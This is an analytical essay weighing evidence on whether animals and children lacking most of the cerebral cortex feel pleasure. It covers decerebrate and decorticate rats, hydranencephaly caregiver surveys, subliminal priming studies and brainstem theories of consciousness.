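In *Oral-Facial Reactivity to Gustatory Stimuli*, Harvey Grill (2014) recalls that he and Ralph Norgren developed their version of the taste reactivity test to study rats that lacked a working cortex and would no longer approach food. When they put tastes into the mouths of decerebrate rats, the rats reacted much as intact rats do, accepting sugar and rejecting quinine. Thalamic rats rejected everything, including sugar, as if it were quinine.

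This is odd, because the thalamic rats had more of their brains left and seemed more normal in most other ways. *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (Grill and Norgren, 1978) compared 10 rats of each kind with 12 intact rats. The thalamic rats climbed their cages and examined objects with their snouts almost as intact rats did. The decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom themselves, although a tail pinch or a squirt of water could make them run, jump and climb. The decerebrate rats kept their fur in good condition, while the thalamic rats' grooming was misdirected and ineffective.

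Grill suggests that the brainstem can produce both acceptance and rejection, and that signals from higher brain regions influence which one occurs. This fits Ho and Berridge's proposal that the pallidum restrains circuits that generate disgust. If those circuits are in the thalamus, hypothalamus or upper brainstem, a thalamic rat would have lost the restraint but kept the circuits. Cutting off the brainstem would then remove the influence of both the pallidum and the disgust circuits. But nobody has identified the neurons responsible. The rejection may also not be fixed, since rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus reject sugar after a tube feeding but accept it when hungry.

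Hunger also changes how decerebrate rats react to taste. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, found that food-deprived decerebrates swallowed a taste that they had rejected when full. So even the brainstem's reaction depends on more than the chemical on the tongue. But the same rats, unlike intact ones, kept accepting a new taste after the experimenters had repeatedly paired it with injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness.

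Grill describes an experiment in which intact rats tasted sugar and then suffered nausea, a foot shock or lower-gut discomfort from lactose. All of them later drank less sugar, but only the rats that had been nauseous rejected it when it was put in their mouths. The decerebrate rats had apparently lost this ability to reevaluate a taste, so it depends on something above the brainstem, though not necessarily the cortex.

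Decerebrate rats can remember a taste briefly. In *Reward comparison in chronic decerebrate rats* (1997), rats received two-second squirts of sugar water, 30 seconds apart, 40 times a day. Intact rats licked more for a strong solution than for one a tenth as strong, whether the two alternated within a session or came on different days. Decerebrate rats did so only when the solutions alternated within a session. This requires retaining something about one squirt until the next, so their brainstems must store information for at least half a minute.

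Given these results, lip-licking alone can't show whether an animal feels pleasure. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, assume that mammals and birds need their forebrains to feel anything. If they are right, decerebrate rats lick at sugar, lick more when hungry and compare one taste with another without feeling any pleasure. Otherwise, the rats may enjoy sugar, but we would need a reason besides the licking to think so.

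The same is true of other reactions that look emotional. Mason and Lavery cite a report that decerebrate chicks made "contentment calls" when they were warm and distress calls when they were cold. Decerebrate rats cry out and bite at an injury, but go back to grooming as soon as the painful stimulus stops. An intact rat would nurse the wound and avoid the experimenter.

### Learning to get a reward

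Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély reported in 1973, and again in *The thalamic rat* (1974), that rats without most of their forebrain could learn responses that earned them rewarding electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus. This is operant learning, in which an animal does something more often because of what follows. A reflex triggered by the current could not explain the learning, because the current came after the response.

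*Hypothalamic self-stimulation in rats with one hemisphere isolated anterior to the midbrain* (1983) describes an experiment in which the experimenters removed the telencephalon, which includes the cortex, striatum and pallidum, on one side of the brain. On the other side, they left the forebrain in place but cut it off from the brainstem below. The rats still stimulated themselves through electrodes in either hemisphere. This experiment is less conclusive than removing the telencephalon on both sides, since the isolated forebrain might still have communicated with the rest of the brain through fibers that cross the midline.

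Both experiments suggest that stimulation can be rewarding without a cortex, but they are weaker evidence of pleasure, because intact rats will also work for stimulation that doesn't increase 'liking'. If Huston and Borbély's rats resembled Grill and Norgren's, they would have gaped at sugar but still worked for the current. I therefore think these rats are better evidence of 'wanting' without a cortex than of pleasure without one.

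### Play

Decorticate rats do much more than thalamic rats. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, writes that after decorticate rats recover, a casual observer would not notice anything badly wrong with them in an ordinary cage. They stand, climb, swim, groom, eat and defend themselves. Females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise pups to maturity, though their care is deficient in some ways.

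Play is probably the best evidence of pleasure in animals without a cortex, because young rats play without getting food or any other obvious immediate benefit. In 1994 Jaak Panksepp and colleagues studied play in rats whose cortex had been removed soon after birth. White (2026), in *Affect before diagnosis*, reports that these rats play about as vigorously as intact ones. Merker says that their play differs from normal play in some details but has the same general form.

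Researchers often measure play in rats by counting how often one rat pins another on its back. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw, in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, point out that a pin requires one rat to attack and the other to defend itself in a particular way. If rats without a cortex pinned each other less often, they might be less eager to play, or they might be just as eager but move more clumsily or defend themselves differently. To tell these possibilities apart, experimenters have to score attacks and defenses separately.

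An intact partner might also organize the play for both animals. Whishaw and Kolb found something similar in their 1985 study of mating, where decorticate males could copulate partly because the female's hopping, turning and kicking regulated their approaches. Pellis and colleagues paired decorticate rats with each other as well as with intact rats, a good way to check how much of the play depends on the partner.

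A rat could be strongly drawn to play without liking it, so even vigorous play doesn't prove enjoyment. Intact rats make high-pitched chirps when they play, and many researchers treat these chirps as a sign of a positive state. Recording them during play between two rats without a cortex would be more informative than counting attacks, though the chirps might have the same weakness as lip-licking.

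### Panksepp's classroom test

Panksepp asked 16 students to watch pairs of rats and pick out the one without a cortex. In each pair, one rat had lost its cortex at three days old and the other had undergone sham surgery, which leaves the brain intact. According to White, the students watched for half an hour, and 12 of the 16 chose the wrong animal. Those 12 tended to say that the rat without a cortex seemed more engaged and more interested in its surroundings.

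If the students had each been guessing independently, at least 12 would have been wrong only about 4% of the time, which suggests they were responding to a real difference between the rats but misinterpreting it. White concludes that the cortex normally restrains emotion, so emotion is stronger without it. A simpler reading is that decorticate rats are more active and the students took activity as a sign of health.

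White also calls the students trained observers, but they can't have had much practice with decorticate rats. Merker says that an experienced observer can recognize these animals by their posture, movement and appearance. The test shows how normal a decorticate rat can look to an inexperienced observer, but not that the rat was happy, because an animal may explore restlessly without enjoying it, and nobody had asked the students which rat was enjoying itself more.

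### Earlier experiments mostly produced anger

In the most famous early case, described in 1892, the physiologist Friedrich Goltz kept a dog alive for 18 months after removing nearly all of its cerebral hemispheres. It could walk, and it slept and woke. The dog growled and snapped when people handled it, but Goltz saw no signs of joy or affection.

In 1928 Philip Bard studied cats without a cortex, which flew into a rage at the slightest touch. They hissed, arched their backs and lashed their tails. Physiologists called this "sham rage" because they assumed the cats felt no anger. Bard found that the rage depended on the back of the hypothalamus, since it disappeared when he removed that region as well.

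These experiments are good evidence that the brain can organize emotional behavior without a cortex, but nearly all of that behavior was negative. The playing rats are evidence against concluding that anger survives the loss of the cortex and pleasure does not. Goltz's dog had also lost much more than its cortex, and a damaged animal that people keep lifting out of its cage to feed has more occasions for anger than for joy.

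Later work on intact animals helps explain why so much behavior survives without a cortex. Merker reviews experiments in which researchers used electrodes to stimulate different levels of the brain. Stimulating the midbrain (the upper part of the brainstem) and the region around the thalamus and hypothalamus produced the most complete and natural-looking behavior, such as exploring, feeding or defense. Stimulation farther forward or back more often produced fragments of behavior. The cortex may therefore adjust these behaviors and choose between them without having to assemble them.

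### What the animals lose

Rats without a cortex have serious trouble learning about places. Whishaw and Kolb reported in 1984 that these rats could learn to swim to a platform they could see, but not to find a hidden one using landmarks around the pool. White, however, lists complex spatial behavior among these rats' abilities, so the size of the loss may depend on the task. This weakness probably also affects other learning that depends on a whole setting instead of a single cue, such as learning that food appears in one cage but not in another.

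Rats without a neocortex also time their responses abnormally when food becomes available at regular intervals. Intact rats learn to respond mostly near the end of each interval. Rats without a neocortex may have trouble remembering how long they have waited, or they may lack the routines that help intact rats pass the time, such as going back and forth between particular places.

Decorticate animals keep some skilled movements and lose others. In Whishaw and Kolb's mating study, clasping the female was the key movement in turning an approach into copulation. Such losses make the animals less competent, but they have little bearing on whether an animal enjoys what it can still do. For example, a rat that can't find its way back to a sugar bowl might still enjoy the sugar if it got there.

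How much an animal loses also depends on its species, its age and the extent of the surgery. Merker reports that cats decorticated in infancy use vision to get around and can learn a visual discrimination in a maze. *EEG and behavioral studies of chronic cats* describes "diencephalic" cats, whose highest remaining structures are the thalamus and hypothalamus. These cats bumped into objects as if blind, though they perked up their ears and turned toward faint noises. The striatum seems to function fairly well without the cortex in rats and infant monkeys, but less well in cats and adult monkeys. This evidence is patchy, but it is a reason not to assume an adult primate would keep as much function as a rat does.

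### Could all of this be reflex?

A skeptic can accept all these observations and still say that the animals are acting only by reflex. Organized behavior doesn't have to involve feeling, and a long sequence of movements can be as automatic as a knee jerk.

One reply is that a reflex should be the same each time, whereas these animals' reactions depend on the state of their bodies. This rules out the crudest version of the objection, that the reactions are fixed reflexes. But the clearest example is the decerebrate rat that accepts a taste only when hungry, and skeptics are more certain that this rat feels nothing than about any of the other animals. Even a plant's response can vary with its state. Mason and Lavery point out that a mimosa's leaves normally fold up when someone holds a lit match near them, but respond less after being sprayed with the anesthetic lidocaine.

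Learning is a better reply, but only some kinds of learning help. Decerebrate cats can learn which of two tones predicts a shock, and relearn it when the experimenter swaps the tones. Even a rat's spinal cord, disconnected from its brain, can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks. Mason and Lavery therefore distinguish adjusting an innate response from learning an arbitrary new action to get a result. They think the second kind is a more promising sign of feeling.

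Decorticate rats placed in a tank of water learned to escape by climbing onto a platform, but decerebrate rats did not. Decerebrate animals are hard to train because they do so little spontaneously, so this failure could partly reflect their immobility. However, Grill and Norgren's decerebrate rats ran, jumped and climbed when water hit their fur, which suggests that they could make the necessary movements but failed to learn when to use them. So even if a decerebrate rat's behavior is only reflex, the decorticate rat's behavior needs a different explanation.

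That explanation could be habit. Rats with prelimbic damage seem to press a lever out of habit. Decorticate rats have also lost the prelimbic area, so they may repeat whatever has worked before without acting for the sake of the result. If Dickinson and Balleine are right that felt pleasure exists to give goals their value, this kind of learning isn't evidence of felt pleasure. Play in decorticate rats is harder to explain as habit because it starts without training, but for the same reason a skeptic can call it instinct.

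## Do children born without most of their cortex feel pleasure?

A stroke in the womb can destroy most of a child's cortex. Some surviving children smile at familiar voices, laugh during play, and go stiff or quiet when strangers touch them. In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) surveyed 108 caregivers of such children, and most of those who answered a question about mood called their child happy.

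These children are the closest human equivalent of the decorticate rats, and their behavior suggests that a person can show pleasure with very little cortex. But many of them have some cortex left, and few can speak. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who love them or from researchers who were already inclined to think they are conscious.

### Hydranencephaly

In hydranencephaly, the cerebral hemispheres begin to form but are then mostly destroyed. Fluid fills the space they leave, inside a skull that is usually intact. According to the medical reference StatPearls, the most commonly proposed cause is a blockage of both internal carotid arteries, which supply the front and sides of the brain. Other arteries supply the brainstem and the back of the hemispheres, so these regions are more likely to survive. Infections, lack of oxygen and the death of a twin may also cause the condition.

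An experiment on monkeys supports the blocked-artery explanation. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* describes how Myers tied off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of monkey fetuses, put the fetuses back in the womb and let the pregnancies run to term. The monkeys were born with hydranencephaly, mostly when he had operated early in the pregnancy.

In these children, the brainstem survives, and the thalamus usually does too. StatPearls also lists the basal ganglia as preserved, but *Unveiling what is absent within*, a case report on anesthesia, says that often only the brainstem and thalamus are left. This disagreement matters for pleasure because the basal ganglia include the ventral pallidum, and rats with damage there gape in disgust at sugar. Patches of cortex may also remain. *Hydranencephaly* (Neville, 2003) places them mainly at the back of the head. StatPearls adds the orbitofrontal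 area, which contains a hedonic hotspot in rats.

Anencephaly is a different condition, in which the top of the neural tube (the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord) fails to close. Much of the brain, skull and scalp is missing, and the baby usually dies within hours or days. ECU Health's *Cephalic disorders* describes these babies as unconscious, deaf and blind. Older medical writers used "anencephaly" more loosely, for any massive loss of the hemispheres.

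In hydrocephalus, fluid squeezes the cortex against the skull but doesn't destroy it, and patients can improve greatly when the fluid is drained. News stories about people who lead ordinary lives with "almost no brain" are usually about hydrocephalus, so they aren't evidence about life without a cortex.

A newborn with hydranencephaly can suck, swallow, cry and move all four limbs, and doctors may not notice anything wrong for months. This suggests that little of a newborn's behavior depends on the cortex. Irritability and abnormal muscle tone usually appear within weeks. Later, most of the children have seizures, poor vision and severe cerebral palsy.

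Most affected fetuses die before birth and, according to StatPearls, most of the survivors die within a year. Aleman and Merker reject the belief that these children live only days or weeks. They plotted the survival of 357 people from the records of a parents' support group and found that a small, roughly constant fraction died at each age. The oldest was 35 when they wrote. These records probably exaggerate how long the children live, since a family whose baby died in the first week had less reason to join, but they show that some survive for many years.

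### Sugar on the tongue

The work that led to the taste reactivity test began with human babies, some of whom had almost no cortex. *The gustofacial response* (Steiner, 1973) reported on normal newborns and newborns with anencephaly. *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals* (Steiner, 1997) adds that Steiner also tested babies with hydranencephaly, and that he tested the babies with these malformations before their first feed, so they could not have learned their reactions from eating.

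He found that the malformed babies reacted to sweet, sour and bitter tastes with the same faces as healthy ones. Sugar makes people lick their lips and then, often, smile briefly, while citric acid makes them wrinkle their noses and purse their lips. Another baby with hydranencephaly made similar faces at food smells.

Steiner concluded that the brainstem controls these faces and called them a reflex. He thought "pleasure" might be a misleading word for what they express, and preferred to call tastes "acceptable" or "to be avoided". He saw comparable reactions in newly hatched chicks and a freshwater prawn.

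His experiments with adults suggest that the facial expressions usually accompany feelings. When healthy people rated how pleasant tastes and smells were, their ratings correlated with the ratings that two independent, blinded judges gave their expressions. But people with depression showed much weaker facial reactions to sweetness even though they could still rate the taste adequately, so expressions don't always match what people report.

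Steiner described chances to test malformed newborns as rare, so he can't have tested many. Even so, his results are good evidence that human 'liking' reactions to sugar don't need a cortex. They are weaker evidence that the newborns felt pleasure, for the same reason that lip-licking is weaker evidence of felt pleasure in a decerebrate rat.

### Children observed at home

Doctors have often classed children with hydranencephaly as being in a vegetative state, meaning awake but unaware. The pediatric neurologist Alan Shewmon once thought that a person whose cortex had died was dead. In *Recovery from "Brain Death"* (1997), he recalls abandoning this view after meeting children with hydranencephaly who were conscious.

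He and his colleagues Holmes and Byrne then described four children in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999). They assessed the children at home and judged all four to be conscious by the standards of an ordinary neurological examination. The children could tell familiar people from strangers and showed preferences in music. The paper's subtitle calls a diagnosis of vegetative state a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If doctors tell a family that a child is unaware, people may stop talking to her and playing with her, and she may become as unresponsive as expected.

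Shewmon's change of mind makes him more credible, because the children persuaded him to give up a position he had defended in print. But by 1999 he and Byrne were both prominent critics of treating brain death as death, and Byrne had written pamphlets on the subject for pro-life organizations. They could still have judged the children correctly, but examiners with no stake in that debate would be more convincing.

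In 2003 Merker joined an internet group for parents of these children. He read more than 26,000 of their emails and saved about 1,200 that contained informative observations. Messages chosen this way can show what some of the children do, but not how often they do it.

In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, including trips to Disney World, and filmed four hours of video. The children were ten months to five years old. Bower reports in *Consciousness in the Raw* that each had been born missing roughly 80% of the brain.

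Merker reports that the children smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when they disliked something. When an adult they knew played with them, their smiles could build to giggles and then great excitement. They had favorite toys, tunes and videos. Some showed pleasure or excitement as they kicked trinkets hanging from a frame to make a noise, or worked a switch that turned on a toy. Working a switch is an arbitrary action learned for its result, and Mason and Lavery consider such actions a more promising sign of feeling than innate responses.

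### What 108 caregivers reported

Aleman and Merker's survey gives a better idea of how common such behavior is. They invited caregivers through the support group, which then involved about 200 families, and ran the survey from March 2006 through May 2007. Most of the 408 questions concerned health, equipment and daily care, but 106 were relevant to whether the child was conscious. About 90 people answered a typical question. Some answered from memory because 29 of the children had died.

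| Question about the child | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 96% | 4% |
| Knows the immediate family? | 91% | 9% |
| Smiles? | 89% | 11% |
| Recognizes certain voices? | 88% | 12% |
| Is ticklish? | 56% | 44% |
| Anticipates events? | 37% | 63% |
| Shows signs of "wanting more" during play? | 34% | 66% |
| Makes choices? | 27% | 73% |
| Shows awareness of his or her own body? | 24% | 76% |
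| Says and uses words meaningfully? | 14% | 86% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt? | 9% | 91% |

Asked separately about the child's general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", and two couldn't tell. Only 31% said they could build up play so that the child got more and more excited, which suggests that the children Merker met at Disney World were livelier than most.

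The same caregivers therefore reported signs of pleasure and the absence of many functions that might seem necessary for it. Some children must have both smiled and lacked some of these functions, although the percentages don't show this overlap directly. If everyone had answered every question, at least 75% of the children would both smile and use no meaningful words. At least 51% would also show no awareness of their bodies, and at least 14% would have all these features and also not anticipate events.

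It is less certain whether the children lack these functions. A child with severe cerebral palsy may know where it hurts but be unable to reach the spot. Poor vision also makes it harder to learn about one's own body or reach for things. The evidence that the children lack language is somewhat better, because 62% of caregivers said the child didn't understand speech, which is separate from being unable to speak. However, 66% thought the child responded to their name. The children also have some lasting memory, since recognizing a voice requires it.

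The answers about "wanting more" are also hard to interpret. A child who enjoys a game and is indifferent when it ends would be an example of pleasure without "wanting". But these children have few ways to ask for anything. Most caregivers (67%) said the child could call attention to himself or herself, usually by yelling, crying or making some other sound. One said this was most likely when someone had been playing with the child and then stopped.

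The survey included a rough test of self-tickling. Caregivers of ticklish children were asked to move the child's hand over the child's own body as they would when tickling. Only 38% of the 55 who answered said the child reacted. Healthy people and Roger both find their own touch less ticklish than someone else's, so the children may have had a simple model of their own bodies. But a small hand moved by someone else may not tickle well, which could also explain the result.

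### Could caregivers be seeing what they hope to see?

Parents have strong reasons to want a severely disabled child to be happy, so they might exaggerate signs of pleasure. Aleman and Merker reply that parents who exaggerated would have done so throughout the survey. It would have been easy to remember one occasion when the child touched a sore spot or peered around an obstacle, but 91% said they had never seen the first and 87% said they had never seen the second. Most also said that the child didn't give hugs or kisses. They described the children's hearing as much better than their vision, which fits the medical evidence.

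These answers show that the caregivers weren't saying yes to everything, but not that they judged feelings correctly, because it is much easier to see whether a child has rubbed her knee than whether she is happy. A parent might call a child happy when she is only calm and not in pain. Smiling is less open to interpretation than mood, so the 89% figure for smiling is more trustworthy than the 58 answers of "happy".

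To be cautious, Aleman and Merker placed at least fair confidence only in answers where "yes" and "no" differed by 50 percentage points or more. Smiling passes this test, but anticipation, with a gap of 26 points, does not. However, the test measures how much caregivers agree, not whether they are right. If most parents tend to see contentment in a relaxed face, they will agree and may all be wrong. Disagreement is also hard to interpret because the caregivers were describing different children.

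The families also chose to take part. Parents who join a support group and answer hundreds of questions may give their children unusually good care. Parents whose child never responded to them may have been less likely to join or more likely to give up on the survey. Aleman also had a stake in the group as its founder, and Merker was a member.

 Neither fact makes the answers wrong, but both are reasons to want a study by outsiders.

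Aleman and Merker say they have no reason to think their sample unrepresentative. That seems too confident, because they contrast these children with a woman with hydranencephaly who lived in an institution and seemed to be in a vegetative state. So the survey can't establish how many people with hydranencephaly are happy. But one clear case would be enough to show that pleasure can exist without most of the cortex, so selection matters less to that question.

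### Could the smiles be reflexes?

People can smile and laugh without feeling pleasure. Newborns often smile in their sleep. In gelastic seizures, which often begin in the hypothalamus, people laugh uncontrollably without finding anything funny. Since most children with hydranencephaly have seizures, some of their laughter could be epileptic. One caregiver described a child who would snap out of a blank spell and start laughing.

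The children react differently to different people. In the survey, 89% of caregivers said that one person could comfort the child more than another. One wrote that the child smiled at familiar voices but not at strangers'. Of 75 written descriptions of how the child distinguished familiar people from strangers, 60% mentioned inhibition, avoidance or distress, such as going still and looking down when a stranger spoke. This is the best reply to the objection that the reactions are seizures or fixed reflexes to voices, since neither would depend on who was speaking in this way.

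The children's preferences are evidence against a fixed reflex, but a reflex learned unconsciously might still explain them. Steiner mentions that researchers have used babies' reactions to tastes to demonstrate classical conditioning soon after birth. If a child regularly hears their mother's voice just before getting milk, the child might come to smile at the voice without feeling anything.

Smith draws a stronger conclusion from the same preferences. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, he argues that the children have conscious experiences but lack normal cognitive access to them, meaning they can't use these experiences in reasoning or report them. Few researchers have responded to his argument. It assumes that the children feel something when they prefer one person to another, which is what skeptics doubt.

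Aleman and Merker also cite the children's blank spells as evidence of consciousness. The spells resemble absence seizures, which are epileptic seizures in which people briefly lose consciousness. Of 101 caregivers, 60% had seen such spells, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker argue that the child must be coming back to consciousness. But the spells show only that something interrupts the child's responsiveness, and a skeptic can deny that this responsiveness was conscious. When Aleman and Merker wrote, nobody had studied the physiology of the spells in these children.

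### Could the remaining cortex be responsible?

Merker doubts that the leftover patches of cortex do much. The fibers connecting them to the thalamus are often missing, and autopsies have found scarring and other abnormalities in the tissue. Electrical recordings support him. According to StatPearls, an EEG is typically flat or very weak, and tests with sounds show responses in the brainstem but not in the cortex. However, the leftover tissue may sometimes be active, since *Hydranencephaly*, a 2014 review, lists it as a possible source of seizures.

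Aleman and Merker argue that the leftover cortex doesn't explain what these children can do. The cortex that processes vision often partly survives, while the cortex that processes sound hardly ever does, so if the leftover cortex were responsible, the children should see well and hear badly. But 93% of caregivers said the child could hear, and only 31% gave an unqualified yes when asked whether the child could see.

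The results for hearing are good evidence that the children can respond to sounds without auditory cortex. The results for vision are less informative because the children's optic nerves are often damaged, which would impair their sight even if their visual cortex were intact. More importantly, the argument concerns the senses, not pleasure. A child could hear her mother through her brainstem but still need a patch of frontal cortex to enjoy hearing her. This is less likely given that rats still showed 'liking' when Morales silenced their orbitofrontal hotspot, but those rats had the rest of their cortex.

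A case that the neurologist Gamper described in 1926 avoids this problem. The girl was born with anencephaly, in the older, looser sense of the term, and Gamper filmed her behavior. Merker reports that she had a recognizably human smile. After her death, a microscopic examination of her brain found no neural tissue above the thalamus, and even her thalamus didn't work.

Her smile can't have come from leftover cortex, but it is also the easiest to dismiss as a reflex. The play and preferences of the children Merker met are much harder to dismiss that way, but those children may have had some working cortex. A child who behaved as richly as they did, and whose brain had been examined as thoroughly as hers, would be more convincing evidence.

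### Does it matter that the damage came before birth?

Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state. If children with hydranencephaly do better, the early damage may have caused their brains to develop differently. Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne suggested that the brainstem and the structures just above it had taken over some functions the cortex usually performs.

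Merker thinks no such reorganization is necessary. He argues that losing the cortex as an adult also disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from it, whereas a child with hydranencephaly loses her cortex before those circuits depend on it. This fits his broader theory that the upper brainstem can support consciousness by itself. Either explanation would account for the difference between the children and the adults.

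Whichever is right, these children might feel pleasure without most of their cortex, but that would be weak evidence about other people. Someone who lost her cortex at forty might lose all pleasure, even if a child who had never had much cortex could feel it.

### What researchers could measure

There is much less objective evidence about the children's pleasure than about which brain tissue they have, which has been studied with scans, EEGs and autopsies. Steiner tested a few newborns, Gamper filmed one girl, and Merker recorded four hours of video. Aleman and Merker point out that nobody had observed a group of these children systematically over time. None of the studies described here tests whether children with less remaining cortex smile less.

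A simple experiment could address several of the objections. Researchers could record a child's mother and a stranger reading the same sentences, play the recordings to the child in random order and film the child's face. People who didn't know which voice was playing could score the video with the sound off, perhaps using the list of 25 typical movements that Steiner developed for newborns. If they counted more smiles for the mother's voice, parental hopes couldn't explain the difference. An EEG recorded at the same time could help identify seizures, and a scan could show how much cortex the child had left.

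Researchers could also adapt the taste test for children who can swallow safely. If a child smiled at sugar when hungry but not after a feed, her reaction would depend on more than the taste, although hunger also changes decerebrate rats' reactions. Researchers would need to run all these tests in the child's home, with a parent nearby, because many of the children seem to withdraw around strangers.

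## Is pleasure-like behavior without a cortex felt?

Nobody knows whether decorticate rats or children with hydranencephaly feel the pleasure that their behavior suggests. Some neuroscientists think the upper brainstem can produce simple feelings by itself. Others think it only keeps the cortex awake, and that every experience depends on the cortex. The best-known evidence, that brainstem damage can cause a coma, fits both views. Reviewers of the claim that feeling requires a cortex tend to find the evidence weak, but none has shown that a brain without a cortex feels anything.

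Behavior would be better evidence if people always felt their own reactions to rewards. An experiment with thirsty students suggests that they don't.

### Can people react to a reward without feeling it?

In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tried to change people's behavior without changing how they felt. They asked 39 students how thirsty they were, then showed them a series of expressionless faces and asked whether each was a man or a woman. Just before each face, another one flashed for 16 milliseconds. In a set of eight trials, these hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the student's group.

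The students then poured themselves as much of a lemon-lime drink as they wanted. The hidden faces didn't reliably change how much students drank if they weren't thirsty. But a student one standard deviation thirstier than average drank an estimated 12 ml after angry faces, 29 ml after neutral ones and 46 ml after happy ones. The faces had no detectable effect on how pleasant the students said they felt, even when they rated their mood before drinking. If anything, thirsty students felt slightly better after the angry faces.

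In a second experiment, 29 other students took a single sip. Among those who rated the drink immediately, thirsty students would pay about 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted to drink more of it after happy faces, but they didn't find it any sweeter or more delicious. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, had described this kind of effect as unconscious 'liking', but these results look more like unconscious 'wanting', since the faces changed how much thirsty students wanted the drink but not how they rated its taste.

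Winkielman and colleagues checked that students couldn't recognize the hidden faces, but Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues found a flaw in this test in *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* (2012). Students had to pick the face they had just been shown from two faces with the same expression. This showed that they couldn't tell which person they had seen, but not that they had missed the smile. In an earlier experiment with faces shown about as briefly, people could tell the expressions apart better than chance.

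This objection matters less than it might seem, because someone could glimpse a smile and drink more without feeling any happier. A more serious problem, which Winkielman and colleagues concede, is that the mood scales may have missed a weak feeling. Shevrin and colleagues distinguish having an experience from noticing it. At a party, for example, a person may hear a remark from across the room and realize only a moment later that she heard it. Similarly, a student might have felt slightly better without noticing.

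The size of the effect is another reason for caution. *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing* (Rohr and Wentura, 2021) reports that hidden words and faces typically change people's reaction times by only 8 to 25 milliseconds, so it would be surprising if eight brief smiles, compared with eight brief frowns, nearly quadrupled how much thirsty people drank. The groups were also small, and Winkielman and colleagues found no significant effect when they later showed the same students faces with the opposite expression.

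Some other famous priming effects have also failed to replicate. *Behavioral Priming*, a 2012 paper, retested the claim that people walk more slowly after reading words related to old age. Participants walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to. That experiment involved the meanings of words, not reactions to faces, so it doesn't refute the drinking experiment. But it shows that apparent priming effects can be misleading.

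Shevrin and Panksepp disagreed about whether an emotion can be unconscious, and they designed a stricter experiment together. They presented pleasant and unpleasant words so faintly that people couldn't tell whether anything had appeared. Switching from one kind of word to the other changed how powerful people felt, but not how pleasant their feelings were. The collaborators could not agree on whether the words had caused an unconscious emotion or whether people's brains had just registered what the words meant.

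*The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* (2025) rejects the idea of unconscious emotions. It argues that people who believe in them confuse emotion with the processing or behavior that goes with it. This is partly a dispute about the word "emotion". If the students really drank more without feeling any different, a rat might also lick its lips without feeling anything, whatever we call its reaction.

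But the experiment wouldn't show that the rat feels nothing. The students had intact cortices and reported other feelings normally. At most, their behavior shows that a reaction to a reward can go unfelt, which makes it harder to infer feeling from behavior alone. We also need to know what kind of brain can produce feelings.

### Is the upper brainstem enough?

In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed large areas of cortex from people with severe epilepsy, using only a local anesthetic so he could talk to them as he operated. He and his colleague Herbert Jasper reviewed 750 such operations and reported that removing cortex never interrupted a patient's consciousness. Penfield also sometimes set off seizures by accident when he stimulated the cortex, but he never produced the complete electrical pattern of an absence seizure, in which people briefly lose consciousness.

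Penfield and Jasper concluded that consciousness depends on a central system in the upper brainstem, by which they meant the midbrain and part of the thalamus. But they denied that this system could work without the cortex, and none of their patients lost the whole cortex. Their operations therefore show that a person can stay conscious after losing any of several large areas of cortex, which doesn't establish that someone could stay conscious after losing all of them.

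Merker makes the stronger claim. He starts from a problem every moving animal has to solve. Suppose a hungry and thirsty rat smells food on its left and hears water on its right. Which way it should turn depends on which need is more urgent, how far away each thing is and how to get there. The rat can't settle these questions separately, because it can go only one way at a time. Merker thinks the upper brainstem, from the roof of the midbrain to the region around the hypothalamus, combines information about targets, actions and needs so that the animal can do one sensible thing at a time.

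Merker proposes that consciousness evolved to make this possible, and that the cortex later gave consciousness richer contents. A creature with only the basic system would have experiences without knowing that it had them. He illustrates this with an Indian scale of sentience that starts at "This" and reaches self-awareness only at the last stage. A decorticate rat has lost its cortex but not its upper brainstem, so on his theory it can feel. A decerebrate rat would probably have lost the top of the system, which might explain why it does so little on its own.

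The main difficulty with Merker's account is that combining targets, actions and needs doesn't obviously require feeling. A robot vacuum cleaner also has to choose between cleaning a dirty corner and going back to charge. The account explains how an animal without a cortex could behave sensibly, but not why this would feel like anything.

Panksepp thought that feelings are useful because an animal can use them to judge what is good or bad for it, and that they must be conscious to serve this purpose. As Shevrin and colleagues describe his view, emotions come from deep in the brainstem and are always conscious, whereas the thinking that depends on the cortex can be unconscious. But if thirsty people can be drawn to a drink without feeling any different, an unconscious reaction can do at least some of what Panksepp thought required conscious feeling.

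The neuropsychologist Mark Solms defends a similar view in *The Hidden Spring* (2021). *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, a review of the book by Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), explains that he starts from the idea that the brain can process what someone sees without the person being conscious of it, but a feeling has to be felt. Solms concludes that feeling is the most basic kind of consciousness, and he locates its source in the upper brainstem. But the claim that feelings must be felt is true by definition, so it doesn't settle whether a rat's reaction to sugar is a feeling or only 'liking'.

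Solms also argues that animals need feelings to keep track of different needs. A rat can't make up for a lack of water by eating, so its brain has to register hunger and thirst separately, and he thinks it does this by making them feel different. But a car's dashboard has separate gauges for fuel and oil, and the car feels nothing, so tracking needs separately can't be enough to produce feeling.

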